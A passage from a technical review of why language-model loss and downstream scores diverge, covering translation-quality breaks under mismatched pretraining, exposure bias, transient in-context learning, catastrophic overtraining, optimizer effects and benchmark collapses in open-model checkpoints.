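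The exceptions were in English-to-French translation with the two smaller fine-tuning sets. After English-only pretraining, BLEU improved at first, but past a certain amount of pretraining it fluctuated or fell. BLEU also deviated from its curve after German-only and Romanian-only pretraining. In all these cases, the loss on the French translations kept falling along its power law.

The constants show how misleading the trend in loss could be. With the smallest French set, the fitted loss falls by nearly a quarter between 10 and 131 billion tokens of English-only pretraining, but by only about a tenth with the balanced mixture. (The published losses are around 0.00003, far too low to be nats per token, so only their ratios are informative.) Someone who looked at the trend alone would conclude that English text was still helping a great deal, and would wrongly add more. The level of the loss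 was a better guide to which dataset was better, since at 131 billion tokens it was nearly twice as high for English-only pretraining as for the balanced mixture.

### Does a mismatch of languages explain the break?

Isik and colleagues attribute the break to a poor match between the pretraining data and the task. They measure the match with a score based on P_s, the fraction of the pretraining text in the source language, and P_d, the fraction in the language the model translates into:

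match = P_s · P_d + 0.7 · P_s + 0.8 · P_d

For English to French, the balanced mixture scores 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.40 = 1.0. English-only text scores 0.7, because only the middle term remains and it doubles. The table lists the scores for the main experiments and what happened to BLEU with small fine-tuning sets.

| Task | Pretraining text | Match | BLEU with more pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 50% English, 50% French | 1.00 | Rises |
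| English to French | 30% English, 70% French | 0.98 | Rises |
| English to French | 70% English, 30% French | 0.94 | Rises |
| English to French | French | 0.80 | Rises |
| English to French | English | 0.70 | Breaks |
| English to French | German | 0 | Breaks |
| English to French | Romanian | 0 | Breaks |
| English to German | 50% English, 50% German | 1.00 | Rises |
| English to German | German | 0.80 | Rises |
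| English to German | English | 0.70 | Rises |
| English to German | French | 0 | Rises |
| English to German | Romanian | 0 | Rises |

For French, the match score perfectly separates the two outcomes, but so does whether the pretraining text included any French. For German, neither the match score nor the presence of German text predicts the outcome. BLEU for English-to-German translation kept rising even when the pretraining text was only French or only Romanian. Pretraining on English alone didn't cause a break in translation into Romanian either. A low match may be necessary for the break, but it isn't sufficient, and the paper doesn't explain why French behaves differently.

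Pretraining data that matched the translation task poorly were still associated with low scores, even where there was no break. For English to German with the smallest fine-tuning set, the fitted curve at 131 billion tokens reaches about 19 BLEU for the balanced mixture but only about 9 for English-only pretraining.

The match score is also rather crude, and Isik and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions are possible. Their score gives the target language only slightly more weight than the source language, although the experiments suggest that the target language matters much more. For translation into French, French-only pretraining did almost as well as the balanced mixture, while English-only pretraining did much worse. The same was true of German. They leave the reason to future work, but one plausible reason is that the model has to write French, and a small fine-tuning set gives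 it little opportunity to learn how. The score also doesn't account for how closely languages are related. German and Romanian both count as zero for English-to-French translation, though Romanian, like French, descends from Latin.

Other researchers have measured the match directly. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated how much languages help each other for 1,444 language pairs, in a study with 774 training experiments. *Quantifying the Importance of Data Alignment in Downstream Model Performance* (2025) calculates the similarity between two datasets from the texts themselves. It then compares that similarity with the loss on other datasets of small models pretrained on medical abstracts, patents or both. A better measure of this kind might explain the difference between French and German. But a study that measures only loss can't show when BLEU will fall, because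 loss improved smoothly in the translation experiments whether or not BLEU fell.

The decline in BLEU came entirely from lower n-gram precisions, meaning that the translations contained fewer of the reference's word sequences. The brevity penalty was 1 in all the experiments, so the models weren't losing points for short translations.

### Could it be chance?

Isik and colleagues do not describe repeated runs with different random seeds in the main text or appendices, and their plots have no error bars. If the break had appeared in only one run, chance would be a plausible explanation.

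Translations got worse while loss improved in several separate pretraining runs. These produced the English-only, German-only and Romanian-only models, and a smaller English-only T5 with 770 million weights. Repeating the result with two fine-tuning sets adds less evidence, because the models fine-tuned on each set started from the same pretrained checkpoints. The agreement between BLEU, ROUGE and COMET adds even less, because all three scored the same translations. This agreement makes a quirk of BLEU an unlikely cause, but the scores would also agree if a run had gone badly. Overall, a fluke seems unlikely, but the bigger worry is that every case involves English-to-French translation, so something peculiar to the French data could be responsible for all of them.

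No one seems to have independently replicated the experiment. The closest later evidence comes from Nishida and colleagues, who trained a model on Japanese, English and code. Translation was the only one of nine task categories whose score didn't keep fluctuating during pretraining. This fits the idea that translation improves steadily when the pretraining text covers the languages involved. But they gave the model four worked examples instead of fine-tuning it, and they didn't vary the pretraining languages, so the study doesn't test the break between loss and translation quality.

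### A similar divergence without any pretraining

Loss and BLEU can diverge even without a language mismatch. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2022) trained about 200 translation models, with between 80 million and 4 billion weights, directly on translated sentences. They used no separate pretraining stage, so no mismatch with pretraining data was possible.

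The result depended on how the test set was made. In some test sets, the reference was originally written in the target language, and translators produced the source sentences from it. In others, the source sentences were the originals, and the reference was a translation of them. Translated text tends to be simpler and less varied than original text.

Larger models had lower loss whether the reference was original text or a translation. Their BLEU scores also rose with size when the reference was original text, but began to fall beyond a certain size when it was a translation. Ghorbani and colleagues found the same pattern with BLEURT, a neural measure of quality. The gap between large and small models persisted throughout training, so training for too long was not the cause. The abstract of the conference version says only that BLEU stopped improving.

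This may not apply to the French result, because Ghorbani and colleagues varied the size of the model, while Isik and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) reports no major difference between the two kinds of test set when researchers add more translation data instead of enlarging the model, but that comparison used loss and provides little evidence about BLEU. A direct test would score the English-only checkpoints separately on French references originally written in French and on those translated from English.

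### Predicting a translation and writing one

Part of the explanation may be exposure bias, a mismatch between how researchers compute loss and how a model translates. For the loss, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier ones, even where its own prediction would have been different. When it translates, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes this mismatch between training and testing.

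Consider a 20-word translation in which a wrong first word ruins everything that follows, while a later mistake affects only one word.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct first word | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Probability of each later correct word | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Mean loss | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Expected share of correct words when translating | 47% | 37% |

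The later checkpoint is better at 19 of the 20 predictions, and the loss weights all 20 equally, so its loss is lower. But 40% of its translations go wrong at the first word, compared with 10% for the earlier checkpoint. The example is artificial and assumes that the model picks words at random in proportion to their probability.

In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) found evidence of such a mechanism in real models. They trained a German-to-English model on medical text and tested it on subtitles and on legal, technical and religious text. Human judges classified 33–35% of these translations as at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source, compared with 1–2% on medical text. For "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him"), the model produced "Do not pass it."

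They then compared the probability the model gave to the correct translation with the probability it gave to a random medical sentence of the same length. On the unfamiliar text, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the random sentence was about as probable. A model like this can go wrong early and then continue with an irrelevant sentence without giving any of the later words a low probability.

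Wang and Sennrich also tried training the model by scoring whole translations it had produced itself. On unfamiliar text, this reduced the share of unrelated translations by up to a fifth and raised BLEU by up to 0.8 points, but it brought no consistent gain on familiar text. This suggests that exposure bias causes some of the problem, though most of the unrelated translations remained. Wang and Sennrich note that other researchers think the field has exaggerated the role of accumulating errors.

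The method of choosing words also affects translation scores. Translation systems usually use beam search, which keeps several partial translations and extends the most promising ones. When Wang and Sennrich increased the number of partial translations from 4 to 50, one model's BLEU score on unfamiliar text dropped from 11.2 to 9.4, even though its weights, and so its loss, were the same. Ghorbani and colleagues tuned their search settings on one baseline model and used them for every other model, so unsuitable settings may have contributed to the decline they saw in larger models.

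Exposure bias remains a hypothesis for the French result. Models with little or no French in pretraining might be especially prone to starting a sentence badly or drifting away from the source. This would explain how BLEU could fall while loss improved, but not why more English pretraining makes the problem worse or why German is unaffected. Isik and colleagues could test the hypothesis by counting the translations unrelated to their source at each checkpoint, or by repeating the comparison with random sentences. If neither measure got worse as BLEU fell, the hypothesis would probably be wrong.

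### The dispute over an exponential link

Isik and colleagues present the French result as a counterexample to an earlier claim that BLEU follows directly from loss. Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, had trained models with between 393,000 and 56 million weights to translate German, Russian and Chinese into English. They found that

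BLEU ≈ C · e^(−kL)

where L is the loss on held-out translations and C and k are positive constants. If the formula held generally, developers could predict translation quality from loss alone.

The formula has an intuitive justification. Since e^(−L) is the inverse of perplexity, the formula makes BLEU proportional to a power of 1/perplexity. Gordon and colleagues point out that 1/perplexity is roughly the expected share of single words that would match the reference if the model sampled a translation of the same length. They also note weaknesses in this argument, because translation systems use beam search instead of sampling, and BLEU includes longer word sequences, whose expected precision doesn't follow simply from perplexity.

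For any positive C and k, the formula never predicts a fall in BLEU when loss improves, so even one model whose BLEU and loss both fall contradicts it. Both fell in the English-only runs for translation into French. For German, BLEU and loss stayed closely related across all the pretraining datasets, as the formula predicts.

But Gordon and colleagues expected the constants to hold only for a fixed language pair and tokenizer. They also trained every model from scratch on translation data, so they never tested a pretrained model, and they warned that the relationship became noisier below 15 BLEU. Low scores don't seem to explain the French break, because the curve fitted to the English-only runs lies in the high twenties with the 210-million-token fine-tuning set. The French result shows that the formula doesn't hold in general for models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned, but it doesn't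 contradict the original experiments.

Ghorbani and colleagues challenge this more directly, because their models also learned only from translation data. They found a consistent relationship between loss and BLEU on test sets with original text as the reference, but described it with a power law, BLEU = c · L^(−p). They found no such relationship on test sets with translated references. Even where the relationship held, loss didn't fully determine BLEU, since models with a larger encoder translated better than models with a larger decoder at the same loss. The constants seem to depend on the architecture and test set as well as on the languages and tokenizer.

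### Using the curve to judge pretraining data

Isik and colleagues turn their results into a procedure for deciding whether a pretraining dataset is worth using for a particular task:

1. Pretrain for as long as the budget allows, saving checkpoints. Fine-tune some of them on the task and record the task score, not just the loss.
2. Once there are three scores, try to fit the law f(D).
3. If the scores rise and fall so that the law doesn't fit, suspect a poor match and expect more pretraining to make things worse. Compare the best checkpoint so far with a model trained on the task without pretraining.
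4. If the law fits, use it to predict the score after more pretraining. Continue only if the prediction is good enough, and reconsider if the scores later depart from the curve.

The advice to record the task score is good, but a close fit to the first few scores is weak evidence that they will keep rising. The law has three adjustable constants, so it can fit almost any three rising scores. The French scores also rose at first, and a developer who stopped measuring early would have predicted further gains.

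A poor fit is also hard to recognise from the published errors. The two broken English-to-French curves have prediction errors of 0.042 and 0.034. The balanced English-French mixture, which supposedly fits well, has a larger error of 0.061 with the smallest fine-tuning set, so any cutoff that rejected the broken curves would have rejected it too. The break is visible in the shape of the curve, but the paper gives no numerical rule for how large a departure counts as a break.

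The fit also doesn't reliably measure how well the pretraining data matches the task. The law fitted English-to-German scores even after pretraining on French or Romanian alone. Poor fits can also have causes other than a mismatch. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on the relationship between pretraining loss and task scores. They found that only 39% of cases closely fit a linear law after suitable transformations, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

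By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that a law with only two constants accurately describes how benchmark accuracy grows with the training budget, in models with up to 17 billion weights. The law assumes a fixed ratio of training tokens to weights, so it describes a series of models of different sizes, while the translation study follows one model through pretraining. Isik and colleagues also tested their own law on seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks, and report that it describes five of them well. The pretraining text was also English, so these tests don't show what happens when the pretraining data is a poor match for the task.

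Another problem is that the procedure treats a falling score as a sign that further pretraining may not help, but some scores recover, as Olmo 3's arithmetic score did. Comparing the model with one that skipped pretraining avoids this problem, because it measures only what the pretraining data has contributed so far.

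## Small-scale and fine-tuning experiments in which an ability recedes

A model's average loss can fall smoothly while its loss on many individual tokens jumps up and down. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) trained five models with 124 million weights each on the same 5.1 billion tokens of English web text. The runs differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. At each of 222 checkpoints per run, they measured the loss on each of the same million held-out tokens in context.

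They smoothed each token's loss curve and defined the token's forgettability as the sum of all the rises in the curve, each measured from a low point to the next high point. A token whose loss falls steadily scores zero, while one whose loss falls from 10 bits to 2, climbs to 6 and falls again to 3 scores 4. Of the million tokens, 269 were among both the 5% most forgettable and the 5% best predicted late in training. For 92% of these, the loss suddenly rose by more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. A rise that large means the probability of the right token fell to less than a fifth of its earlier value.

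These jumps were consistent across runs. A typical token's curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. Because the runs used different data orders, the text a model had just seen can't explain the jumps that the runs shared. Chang and colleagues conclude that these jumps reflect changes in how the models process text, which happen at similar points in every run.

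One such change is the move from crude statistics to finer ones. At around step 1,000, the models' predictions most resembled those based on token frequency alone, and later those based on sequences of two, three, four and five tokens, in that order. The most forgettable tokens tended to be rare or unlikely given the four tokens before them. A model that gives "the" a high probability everywhere will predict an unusual "the" better than a model that has learned where "the" normally occurs. Chang and colleagues point out that "forgetting" in their sense therefore doesn't always mean the model has become worse.

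The study uses base models without fine-tuning, but it measures loss on tokens rather than success on tasks. The models also went through their training data about six times, so repetition may have contributed to some of the later rises in loss.

### In-context learning that appears and then fades

In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, without changes to the model's weights. Researchers had generally assumed that a model that acquired this ability would keep it. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that small transformers can lose it while their training loss keeps falling.

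The main task used 20 drawings of each of 1,600 handwritten characters, and every character had a fixed label. In each training sequence, the network received eight drawings with their labels, then had to predict the label of a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and three showed one other character, so copying the most common label wasn't enough.

The network could solve this in two ways. It could find a matching drawing in the prompt and copy its label, which is in-context learning. Or it could store the label of every character in its weights and recall the right one, which the researchers call in-weights learning. Both strategies give correct answers in training, so Singh and colleagues tested them separately:

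- To test in-context learning, they showed four drawings each of two characters and labelled the characters 0 and 1 at random. The labels stored in the weights are useless here, and guessing gives 50%.
- To test recall, they kept the usual labels but left the character in question out of the prompt.

In a 12-layer network, accuracy on the in-context test rose, peaked and then declined, while accuracy on the recall test slowly increased. Training accuracy was 100%, and training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most experiments for 50 million steps. The in-context ability also faded in shallower and deeper networks, and when the researchers replaced the drawings with token representations from LLaMA, a family of language models.

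The 2023 paper offered only tentative explanations. Attention, the operation by which a transformer looks up earlier parts of its input, never matches items perfectly, so recall may eventually achieve a slightly lower loss even when both strategies give the right answer. In-context learning and recall also seemed to compete for space in the network. Wider networks kept in-context learning for longer, although extra width didn't consistently help networks trained on data that only in-context learning could solve.

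Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, worked out the mechanism in a network with just two attention layers and a prompt of two labelled drawings. They found that in-context learning works in two steps:

1. The first layer copies information about each drawing into the label that follows it.
2. The second layer finds the label whose attached drawing matches the final one, and copies that label to the output.

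Later in training, the first layer stops copying information from the drawings. The second layer still copies a label from the prompt, but now picks the one that the weights associate with the final drawing. This strategy is a hybrid because the network has memorized which label belongs to which character but still needs that label to appear somewhere in the prompt, even if it is next to the wrong drawing.

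To see which strategy the network was using, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. In-context learning then gives the swapped label, while the hybrid gives the original one. During training, the network went from almost always giving the swapped label to almost always giving the original. When they replaced the second layer at each checkpoint with its final version, the network's behavior after the initial phase barely changed. When they froze the first layer, the shift stopped. Changes in the first layer were therefore responsible for the loss of in-context learning.

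The shared second layer also helps to explain why in-context learning appears. Networks trained on data that required in-context learning made very slow progress, but they learned quickly when researchers gave them the second layer of a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy. The slow development of the hybrid thus provides a component that in-context learning needs, although in-context learning never appears if the hybrid is already complete.

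Singh and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with a small mathematical model:

L = (M₁ + μ) · M₂ + α · |a|² · |d|²

M₁ is the error of in-context learning and M₂ the error of the hybrid. The vector *a* stands for the part of the network that only in-context learning uses, and *d* for the part only the hybrid uses. Both errors also depend on two shared vectors. Because *d* has 160 components and *a* only 20, in-context learning develops first. But even when M₁ reaches zero, a loss of μ · M₂ remains, so training continues to improve the hybrid. The last term penalizes having both strategies at once, and the vector *a* eventually shrinks to zero. The model also predicted a brief setback for the hybrid as in-context learning formed, and the researchers then found one in the real network.

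If μ is zero, in-context learning is as good as the hybrid in the long run, and the faster strategy should persist. The researchers tested this by including in the prompt the exact drawing the network had to label, instead of another drawing of the same character. This made matching easier, and in-context learning persisted. It also persisted in a 12-layer network.

Other changes in the 2023 experiments also helped preserve in-context learning. L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, seemed to prevent the decline over the periods tested, but the decline returned if the penalty was too strong. Using more characters made the decline more gradual. So did making some characters much more common than others, as words are in natural language, but when the imbalance was extreme, in-context learning never appeared.

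Both studies tested the trained networks directly, so their results concern the base model's score. They controlled the data, architecture and test conditions far more tightly than is possible with a large language model. But the main 2023 task had only 32,000 drawings, which the network saw thousands of times, so memorizing labels was unusually useful. The 2023 paper noted that nobody had yet documented this loss of ability in large language models, and suggested that the many rare words in natural text might be delaying it. The mechanism is still a useful example of competition between strategies, which may also occur in large open models.

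### Better base models that are worse after fine-tuning

The other experiments compare models after fine-tuning, when performance can be better or worse than the base model's score suggests. In *Amuro & Char*, an early study of this kind, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. For each task, they used the same fine-tuning data and the same number of passes through it for every checkpoint.

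The tasks fell into two groups. On some, such as HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, the base model improved early in pretraining and then levelled off, and fine-tuning added little at any checkpoint. On others, including MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the base model's score stayed flat throughout. After fine-tuning, however, later checkpoints did better on MNLI than earlier ones, so pretraining had improved the model in a way that its base score didn't show. These gains tapered off after roughly 424,000 steps. The study covers the checkpoints of only one small model, and it didn't measure how much results varied between repeated fine-tuning runs.

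In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared OLMo-1B after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The later base model was better on every task they tested. But after both were fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations often used to train assistants, the later model scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its overall performance dropped to the level of a model pretrained on half as many tokens. The researchers call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

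The experiments used the best learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) for each checkpoint and averaged three fine-tuning runs, so a single bad run can't explain the result. Results were more mixed when the model was fine-tuned to handle images. More pretraining continued to improve its score on image tasks, but its score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, got worse.

Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call progressive sensitivity, meaning that the same change to a model's weights does more damage the longer the model has trained. Suppose that further pretraining lowers the base model's loss on general text from 3.00 to 2.95, but fine-tuning then adds 0.20 to that loss instead of 0.10. The loss after fine-tuning rises from 3.10 to 3.15, even though the base model has improved.

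In experiments on models with 15 to 90 million weights, pretrained on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights raised a model's loss more the longer it had been pretrained. As a result, the loss of the altered models first fell with more pretraining and then rose. With more noise, the rise began earlier. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

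Even with the learning rate that worked best on each fine-tuning task, loss on general web text eventually rose for four of the tasks, including mathematics and code. Loss on the task itself eventually rose for two classification tasks. A lower learning rate can reduce the damage, but it may also prevent the model from learning the new task well.

They also proved a version of the result for a two-layer linear network that learns a series of patterns, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a pattern of strength s reduces the base loss by s², but it also gives the noise in each layer another route to the output, which adds 2dγ²s to the loss, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. Once the next pattern is weaker than 2dγ², learning it raises the loss of the network with noise added. Fine-tuning has a similar effect in this setting if the new task differs enough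 from pretraining.

Sensitivity alone doesn't seem to explain why English-only pretraining eventually made French translations worse. It predicts that fine-tuning will damage existing abilities and, in severe cases, performance on the new task too. But in the translation experiment, loss on the new task kept improving while translation quality fell.

### Is it the amount of data or the learning rate?

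Springer and colleagues acknowledge that the OLMo-1B comparison is confounded. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, so the later checkpoint had both seen more text and trained at a lower rate. They also found no overtraining in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with roughly 3,000 for the smaller model, so the problem might still appear with more data.

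Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling learning rate is the main cause. Their explanation relies on sharpness (the opposite of the flatness discussed earlier), which measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights change. In simple forms of gradient descent, sharpness tends to grow until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Cutting η to a tenth therefore raises this limit tenfold. Fine-tuning a sharper model with the same settings should cause more forgetting.

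The best evidence comes from SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights. Its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose rapidly when the rate began to fall. Forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same time. Apertus, a model with 8 billion weights, showed the same pattern in sharpness. Rofin and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't prove that lowering the learning rate caused these increases.

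The smaller experiments by Springer and colleagues partly address the objection because the learning rate fell to zero in every run, however long. Sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so these experiments don't fully separate the two explanations. Researchers could separate them by varying the length of the constant phase while keeping the final decay the same.

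Some of the damage is avoidable whichever explanation is right. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, used an approximation that separates forgetting into two factors:

forgetting ≈ ½ · (distance the weights move)² · (sharpness in that direction)

One study pretrained small models with either AdamW, a standard optimizer (the rule that turns the training signal into weight updates), or sharpness-aware minimization, which favors weights whose loss stays low even after they change slightly. In one comparison, both kinds of model were fine-tuned on code until they reached the same loss on it. Loss on general text rose by 0.5 in the AdamW model and by only 0.1 in the other.

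The sharpness-aware models started with a similar or higher base loss, so a better base model can't explain their advantage. Watts and colleagues also compared models with the same base loss to check whether the method simply trains more slowly and so stops short of the sensitive stage, and the advantage remained. Shortening the final phase of falling learning rates also reduced forgetting. The shortest phase they tried, 5% of training, was best for fine-tuning, while 20% gave the lowest base loss.

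They then took an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint trained on 4 trillion tokens and continued pretraining it for another 50 billion. Using the sharpness-aware method in this last stage reduced forgetting, measured here by benchmark scores, by 31% after fine-tuning on a mathematics dataset. The study shares several authors with the original overtraining paper, but Rofin and colleagues, at a different university, also found that sharper models forget more.

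None of these experiments shows that more pretraining lowers a base model's score. They matter mainly to developers choosing a checkpoint for further training, because the checkpoint with the lowest loss may not be the best starting point.

### Muon, AdamW and the margin-to-spread ratio

The choice of optimizer can also make base loss misleading. Muon, a newer optimizer, makes the update to each weight matrix equally strong in every direction. It usually reaches a lower pretraining loss than AdamW, and developers have used it or its variants for large models such as Kimi K2.

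In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested whether this advantage survives fine-tuning. They pretrained models with each optimizer, tuning its settings separately. The models had 30 to 600 million weights and were trained on 150 million to 154 billion tokens. They were then fine-tuned on two mathematics datasets, one instruction dataset and one dataset of texts about music. In total, the team made nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs.

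A model can learn more of a new task by forgetting more of what it knew, so the researchers compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each optimizer, Muon or AdamW, could reach. They plotted loss on the new task against loss on general text for many fine-tuning settings and measured the distance between the two optimizers' curves. With 60 million weights and 2.4 billion pretraining tokens, Muon gave the better trade-off after fine-tuning on a mathematics dataset. With more pretraining data, AdamW did, even though Muon had the lower pretraining loss at every amount of data. The result also held when the researchers chose the pretraining settings that worked best after fine-tuning.

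On the same dataset, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per weight (about 10 billion tokens) for the smallest models but at only 10 tokens per weight (about 6 billion tokens) for the largest. The largest models therefore reached this reversal before they had received the roughly 20 tokens per weight that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

To explain the reversal, Li and colleagues propose a measure of how easily a change could overturn a prediction. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The margin-to-spread ratio is

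ρ = h/κ

where h is the average gap between the correct token's logit and the wrong ones, and κ is the standard deviation of the wrong logits. A high ratio means that the correct token stands well clear of the others.

Suppose there are only four possible tokens, and the model's logits change during training as follows.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct token | 6 | 12 |
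| Logits of the wrong tokens | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 4, 8 |
| Loss | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Average gap, h | 4 | 8 |
| Spread, κ | 0.82 | 3.27 |
| Margin-to-spread ratio, ρ | 4.9 | 2.4 |

The gaps have doubled, so the loss improves, but the spread has quadrupled, so the ratio halves. Li and colleagues proved a lower bound on the average share of wrong tokens that stay below the correct one after random noise disturbs the logits. If the noise is as large as the spread, the bound is ρ²/(ρ² + 3), which is 89% for the earlier checkpoint in the example and 67% for the later one.

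They also studied a simplified memory in which a single matrix stores N facts in d dimensions. As N/d grows, ordinary gradient descent improves relative to Muon. After one update, its margin-to-spread ratio approaches 3π/8 (about 1.18) times Muon's. The proof covers only one step on random data and uses gradient descent instead of AdamW, but simulations of 10,000 steps showed the same trend.

In the real language models, the researchers measured the ratio on held-out text, at positions where the model predicted correctly. Muon had the higher ratio after little pretraining, and AdamW had the higher ratio after a lot, which parallels the results after fine-tuning. The two reversals didn't necessarily happen at the same budget, because performance after fine-tuning also depends on the base loss. The parallel supports the explanation but doesn't establish that a lower ratio causes more forgetting.

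This study compares optimizers by the loss of their models after fine-tuning, not by benchmark scores. AdamW can overtake Muon even if both produce better fine-tuned models with more pretraining data, so the reversal alone doesn't show that extra pretraining made either optimizer's models worse.

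## Language model checkpoints: collapses, recoveries and slow declines

Base models can also get worse at a task partway through an ordinary large pretraining run. The most detailed evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who tested checkpoints of four open models: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion weights, and Apertus, a multilingual model from Switzerland, with 8 and 70 billion. All four had trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for models of their size, so undertraining can't explain the results.

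The study covers the main stage of pretraining, in which the text is in random order, but not the later stages, in which developers change the mix of data. Olmo 3 has hundreds of checkpoints from the main stage and Apertus has just over 40, so the finer detail comes from Olmo 3.

### Six tests with a tempting wrong answer

Wen and colleagues wrote six tests, five of which pair the correct answer with a wrong one that a shallower strategy would produce. The table gives one example of each.

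| Test | What the model sees first | Question | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped Answer | Film reviews with reversed labels, so praise counts as "Negative" | Label a favorable review | Positive | Negative |
| Repetitive Answer | Algebra problems whose answer is always 83 | 89 = 73 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive Answer | Sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 32 | 68 − 62 | 33 | 6 |
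| Truthy Answer | Obviously true and obviously false claims, correctly labelled | Silver conducts electricity better than copper | False | True |
| Intuitive Answer | Nothing | A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Multi-hop Persona | 90 everyday facts about Adolf Hitler, without the name | Who is your doctor? | None | Theo Morell |

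The arithmetic collapse described earlier occurred on the Successive Answer test. Olmo 3 32B scored over 80% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and over 80% again after 2.21 trillion. Each score is the average of four runs with different solved examples in the prompt, so a score of 0% means the model failed with all four sets of examples.

Accuracy also swung widely in the other tests. From 2 trillion tokens onward, Olmo 3 32B could name Hitler from the facts about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on the follow-up questions moved between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The smaller Olmo 3 more often kept giving the tempting answer. It scored close to 0% on a letter-counting version of the Repetitive Answer test throughout pretraining, and almost always gave the intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball problem. The Apertus models showed similar swings, so a fault in the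 Olmo 3 checkpoints is an unlikely cause.

Some of these swings rest on less evidence than others. The persona test has only five questions for each historical figure, so a change in one answer can move the score by 20 points, even though the researchers sampled 200 responses to each. The Intuitive Answer test has 600 questions, but they are three problems repeated with different numbers and objects. Most of the other tests use several hundred to a few thousand distinct questions.

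A collapse on these tests shows that the model has started to follow a different cue, but it may still be able to do the task when the prompt contains no misleading pattern. A model that labels a favorable review "Positive" has understood the review, and it loses the point only because the examples in the prompt reversed the labels. Similarly, after 32 answers in sequence, 33 is a reasonable guess about how the text continues, although it is wrong as arithmetic.

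### Testing the rival explanations

Scores remained stable when Wen and colleagues ran the same models on ten common datasets, including sentiment classification, mathematical word problems and general knowledge, with the same scoring method. If the checkpoints were simply erratic, these scores should have jumped too. The models classified reviews accurately when the labels in the prompt were correct, so they could still recognise sentiment when they failed the flipped version.

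*ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, gives similar evidence from another run. Its developers tested 54 checkpoints between 40 billion and 4.19 trillion tokens. Averaged over groups of five checkpoints, scores rose over the last 1.7 trillion tokens by 2.6 points on MMLU and 7.1 on HumanEval, a test of writing code. But this comparison could easily miss a brief fall, because averaging would shrink a collapse at a single checkpoint to a fifth of its size, and the checkpoints were on average about 80 billion tokens apart.

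The collapses don't come from tiny changes in probability near the scoring threshold. Wen and colleagues also plotted the probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting one, and this difference made large jumps. A threshold effect could lower accuracy without such jumps. If the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.51 to 0.49 on every question, and the tempting answer had the rest, accuracy would fall from 100% to 0% while the difference moved only from 0.02 to −0.02.

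Even so, a single change in how strongly the model follows sequences could reduce accuracy to zero without the loss of hundreds of separate skills, because every question in the arithmetic test has a wrong answer that continues a sequence. Suppose the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the sequence-continuing answer is normally distributed across questions, with a standard deviation of 1 nat. An accuracy of 81% then implies a mean difference of 0.9 nats. If the difference falls by about 4 nats on every question, almost none of the 494 answers will be right. In an ordinary benchmark, the wrong answers have less in common, so changes on different questions are more likely to cancel out.

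The difference in probability can also fall because the tempting answer becomes more probable, as "magma" did in the earlier example. The scores could therefore have collapsed even if the loss on the text of the correct answers stayed steady.

Poor instruction following is a weak explanation for the variation on most of the tests, because they use likelihood scoring. The persona test is the exception because it has no set wrong answers, so the model has to write its own. Part of the variation on that test could come from how the model responds to the format.

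### Is the optimizer to blame?

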